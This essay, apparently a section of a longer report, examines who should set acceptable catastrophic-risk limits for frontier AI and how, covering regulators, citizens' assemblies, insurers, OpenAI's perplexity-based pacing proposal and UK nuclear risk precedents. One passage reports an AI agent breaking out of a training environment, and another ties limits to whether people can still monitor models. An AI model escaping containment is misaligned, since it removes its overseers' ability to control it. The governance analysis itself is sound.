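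A limit could be easier to enforce for AI than for climate. Almost everyone on Earth causes some emissions, but only a few companies build frontier models, most of them in the United States and China. Those two governments could in principle agree on a limit and impose it on most of the relevant developers without waiting for nearly 200 countries. But most of the people exposed to the risk would then have no say in the decision. In Paris, the island states could push for a stricter limit because they took part in the negotiations.

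## Proposals for deciding AI risk levels outside the company

Small island states influenced the Paris temperature limit partly because they took part in the negotiations. People exposed to AI risk have no such role in setting acceptable risk levels, but some experts support moving the decision away from developers. In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 ways of reducing systemic risks from general-purpose AI. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Depending on the type of risk, between 51 and 78 percent agreed that risk thresholds set by third parties would be effective.

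That is a majority for every type of risk, though the sample of specialists was small. They were asked whether such thresholds would work, not who has the right to set them. A third party could also be almost anyone, from a regulator to an insurance company.

### Regulators and legislatures

The most common proposal is for a regulator to set acceptable risk levels. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It argues that regulators should in principle set this tolerance "through democratically legitimate processes", as in aviation.

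In their scheme, the accepted level determines how strong a developer's safeguards must be. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year. The safeguards must remove 90 percent of that risk if the regulator accepts 1 in 1,000, and 99 percent if it accepts 1 in 10,000. A developer that can't reduce the risk to the accepted level must pause development. Until a regulator sets that level, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

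A regulator needs a specific mandate. If a statute requires it only to keep risk "acceptable", officials have to guess how much risk the public would tolerate, and they may allow too much when the industry or the president presses them. In the United States, courts might also overturn their decisions, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

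A legislature has the authority to set acceptable risk levels, which a regulator may lack. California's legislature could add a maximum likelihood to the harm it has already defined, and Congress could do the same in one of the bills it may consider next year. But legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from its ban on additives that cause cancer. It would be sensible for the legislature to set the maximum risk and a date for reviewing it, and for a regulator to turn that maximum into tests and update them as models change.

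### Panels and citizens' assemblies

A panel could advise the legislature or regulator on the acceptable level of risk. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that developers and governments set thresholds through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders. They tried a version of this on their own paper. Their first draft, published in November 2024 after a round table, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After collecting comments by email and holding an online workshop in December, they widened the paper to include harms such as large-scale discrimination. People from universities, companies, civil society and government took part.

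Consultation can change which harms count as intolerable, which developers now decide for themselves. But the paper offers a template for setting thresholds and deliberately avoids drawing red lines, and its participants did not necessarily endorse the recommendations. A panel whose members disagree about values may agree much more easily on a procedure than on a numerical risk limit.

Whoever appoints a panel can influence its conclusions. When the White House agreement was signed in September 2026, President Trump was planning a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could be useful, but a president who wants rapid development can appoint people who agree with him, much as the FDA put promoters of peptides on its peptide panel.

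A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by choosing its members by lot. They hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence over several weekends, and vote on recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a referendum in 2018. The question was at least as contentious as any about AI, and the members coped with detailed medical and legal evidence.

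In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but added, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism." That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Neither company has asked an assembly how much catastrophic risk the company may impose.

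A citizens' assembly has no power to enact its proposals. France convened 150 citizens on climate policy in 2019, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly's members are also unelected, so its verdict on AI would count as ratification only if a legislature or regulator adopted it. Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of witnesses, which matters a great deal when experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand.

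### Insurers

Insurers could price AI risk before anyone agrees on a limit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks.

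This would give the public an estimate from somebody with no stake in releasing the model. But an insurer considers only the claims it might have to pay. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 billion, and the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and sets its premium somewhat above that. If each life is worth $10 million, a little less than American agencies assume, the expected harm is

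0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion a year,

a thousand times the expected payout. The developer would pay for a tiny part of the danger and the victims would bear the rest.

Insurance also lets a company take any amount of risk if it can afford the premium. Insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate harms, such as fraud or failures in business software, where insurers can learn from claims and bankruptcy is unlikely. For pandemics, Carpenter's pricing exercise might still give useful evidence to whoever sets the limit.

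### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Developers could also agree on limits among themselves. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

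OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind their competitors. In September, it suspended work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training environment, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". A common limit would make competitors share that disadvantage, which Anthropic's policy of unilateral restraint could not do.

As a measure of capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had published the company's scores eight days earlier and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

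(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives the first correct piece a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8 has a perplexity of (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from training a model below a certain perplexity until they met the safety condition.

The measure is a single number that doesn't depend on a company's view of what counts as "significant uplift". But it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then greatly improve models through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had adopted GPT-4's score as their limit in 2023, they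 could have built a model as capable as GPT-5.2 while barely breaching it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, two years under a fixed perplexity limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed them to put more effort into later stages of training.

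Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That would be counterproductive, since companies would respond to a safety limit by relying more on a stage of training that the limit does not measure.

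In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe one way a company could game such a limit. It could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice a trick this crude, but perhaps not a subtler one. The three also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance suddenly when it loosened. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because a flawed standard can be improved.

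These are mostly problems with the measure, and adding other tests could reduce them. The larger problem is who decides. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them, so the companies would both set the limits and be the only parties bound by them. A Chinese developer that didn't sign, or an American one that left, could still cross them. Constantin reports that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A pact among competitors to hold back their products might also need a government's approval under competition law.

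OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It said much the same in 2023, but three and a half years later it has not proposed a way for society to decide. Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not settle how much risk is acceptable, because a limit on capability is another capability threshold. The accepted risk would depend on which safeguards count as "adequate", a judgment OpenAI made by itself when it released Astra.

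### An international body

A limit that binds only American companies would leave everyone exposed to risks from developers elsewhere, so some proposals are international. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the power to inspect the most capable AI projects. In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

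At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* interpreted this as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits set by the industry. But the Paris summit's closing statement, in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

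The IAEA is also an incomplete model. Behrens and Özcan explain that many of its safety standards are not binding and leave the choice of specific risk thresholds to national authorities. American operators must show that the chance of severe damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while France's threshold is 1 in 100,000. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could therefore inspect laboratories in every country without deciding how much risk they may create.

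The usual objection to a treaty is enforcement, because countries fear their rivals will cheat. Felix Choussat replies in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. This would be intrusive but technically feasible, so the obstacle is largely political. A two-country agreement would also be much quicker to negotiate than a global treaty. Other countries would have little say in it, though some might reasonably prefer a strict limit they did not choose to no limit at all.

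### Three ways to find an acceptable level

Any of these bodies would still need a way to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Researchers have worked on that problem since the 1960s, mostly because of nuclear power.

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk levels from the risks people already took. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated monetary benefits for activities such as flying, driving, hunting and using electricity. He concluded that people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones, and that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

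The method relies on behaviour instead of opinions, but it assumes that people have accepted whatever they put up with. Many people who breathed coal smoke in 1969 did not know how dangerous it was or could not afford to move. For AI, the method is close to circular. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but we can't infer that they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic, since few of them have heard such an estimate and none can avoid the risk by closing their account. Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks still suggests that a limit for AI should be far stricter than one for skiing.

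For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to judge how much safer or riskier 30 activities and technologies could acceptably be. These included bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. To keep participants from asking for zero risk, the researchers defined an acceptable level as one at which more safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it.

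Participants thought most of the 30 activities were too risky, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, and less from those that were involuntary, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic. An AI-assisted pandemic would be all three. The participants were few and unusually interested in politics, so their exact ratings are weak evidence of what Americans in general think.

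Pollsters have seldom asked the public what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. They usually ask about worry or support for regulation. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. This is evidence that people want caution, but "proven safe" means different things to different people. One respondent may want a risk below 1 in a million, while another may only want most scientists to be reassured.

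Asking for a number would bring its own difficulties. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is almost the same as a 1 percent risk over a century, since

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

but many people would probably accept the first and refuse the second. A good survey would put the question both ways, give familiar comparisons, and describe the benefits that people would lose under a stricter limit. It could then show the range of views, though not how to choose between a cautious majority and a minority willing to gamble.

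The remaining method is to calculate costs and benefits, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. With each life again worth $10 million, the attack would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 without the safeguard, the safeguard saves an expected $5 billion a year, far more than it costs, but if the chance is 1 in a million, it saves only $5 million. Experts can't yet say which estimate is closer to the truth.

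Even when the probabilities are agreed, the method can give very different results depending on its economic assumptions. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modelled a society in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction. In one version, the best policy was to keep using AI for about 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction would have reached about one in three. When he assumed that extra income loses its value to people more quickly, the acceptable chance fell to a few percent. Both versions use standard economic assumptions. Such a calculation can show which assumption matters most, but it would be reckless to take a risk limit directly from it.

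### How Britain stated its nuclear limits

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), drew on all three methods and published the resulting numbers. A public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear reactor, held 340 days of hearings between 1983 and 1985. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to judge how regulators were controlling it. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the level of risk it considered tolerable.

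The HSE did so in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and invited comments. It issued a revised version with these limits in 1992.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | How the HSE treated it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a worker in any industry should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from any large industrial plant |
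| 1 in 100,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

The HSE started from risks that people already ran, as Starr had. Workers in the most dangerous jobs, such as some kinds of mining, faced about a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and the average risk of dying on the roads was close to 1 in 10,000. The HSE then asked the public for its opinion. For risks between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, it applied a form of cost-benefit test. Behrens and Özcan explain that operators must reduce these risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means showing that any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it was worth.

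The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguished tolerating a risk from finding it acceptable. It described tolerating a risk as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits". That describes what AI developers ask of the public more accurately than their usual word, "acceptable".

The process had faults. The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987, a year before the limits were published, so the people who argued at the inquiry could not use them. Parliament never voted on the limits. But a public body with legal authority adopted them, gave its reasons, and revised its document after hearing objections. No AI developer or regulator has yet done this for a catastrophic AI risk.

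The limits for individuals would not suit AI, because a reactor mainly endangers people nearby. If frontier AI exposed all 8 billion people on Earth to the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million a year, it would kill 8,000 of them a year on average. The HSE later published a separate limit for large accidents, based on the risk society had tolerated from the oil and chemical sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Since 2001, it has regarded the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years.

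California's law sets a similar minimum harm but no maximum likelihood, a gap the British figure would nearly fill. If California applied that figure to each of five developers, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 1 percent over a decade. Legislators might well want a stricter limit, since AI could help start a pandemic and a chemical plant can't, but they would have a published figure to debate.

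### Expertise, speed, secrecy and uncertainty

Companies object that outsiders know too little about their models. Outsiders' capacity to check a developer's estimates is limited, as the EU's evaluation unit began its enforcement work with only 36 staff, but this is a weaker reason to let developers choose the acceptable level of risk. British nuclear operators also know their own reactors best. They write the safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough, and the regulator judges it by a standard that the operator did not choose. AI developers could write safety cases for an outside body to judge in the same way.

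The speed of AI development is a better argument against detailed rules than against a limit on risk. Tests for dangerous abilities can become obsolete within months, but the amount of risk people will tolerate probably changes much more slowly. Britain has used largely the same limits on nuclear risk for more than 30 years. If a legislature set a maximum probability of harm, a regulator could apply it to each new model without another vote.

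The need for secrecy is a reason to withhold the tests, as the American government does with its classified benchmark, but not to withhold the risk limit. Examiners from an outside body can see the tests and a developer's trade secrets under confidentiality rules like those for nuclear inspectors.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure the risk. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem because they couldn't wait for enough meltdowns to calculate how often they happen. Engineers instead estimated how often each pump, valve and backup system would fail, then combined the results. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to break each route to disaster into steps in the same way and have experts estimate how likely each step is. The method will be less reliable for AI because attackers look for weaknesses in safety systems, which makes their success harder to predict than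 a pump failure.

An outside body would therefore need a rule for handling expert disagreement as well as a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and five experts put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. The middle estimate, 1 in 20,000, is within the limit. The average is about 1 in 2,200, more than four times the limit, mostly because of the 1 in 500 estimate.

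Science can't settle which rule to use. Using the middle estimate prevents one alarmist from blocking a useful model, while using the average accounts for the chance that the alarmist is right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises erring on the side of safety when data are limited and settling for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", which favours the average when the harm could be catastrophic. The body should announce its rule before the experts report, because afterwards everyone will know which rule would allow the model's release.
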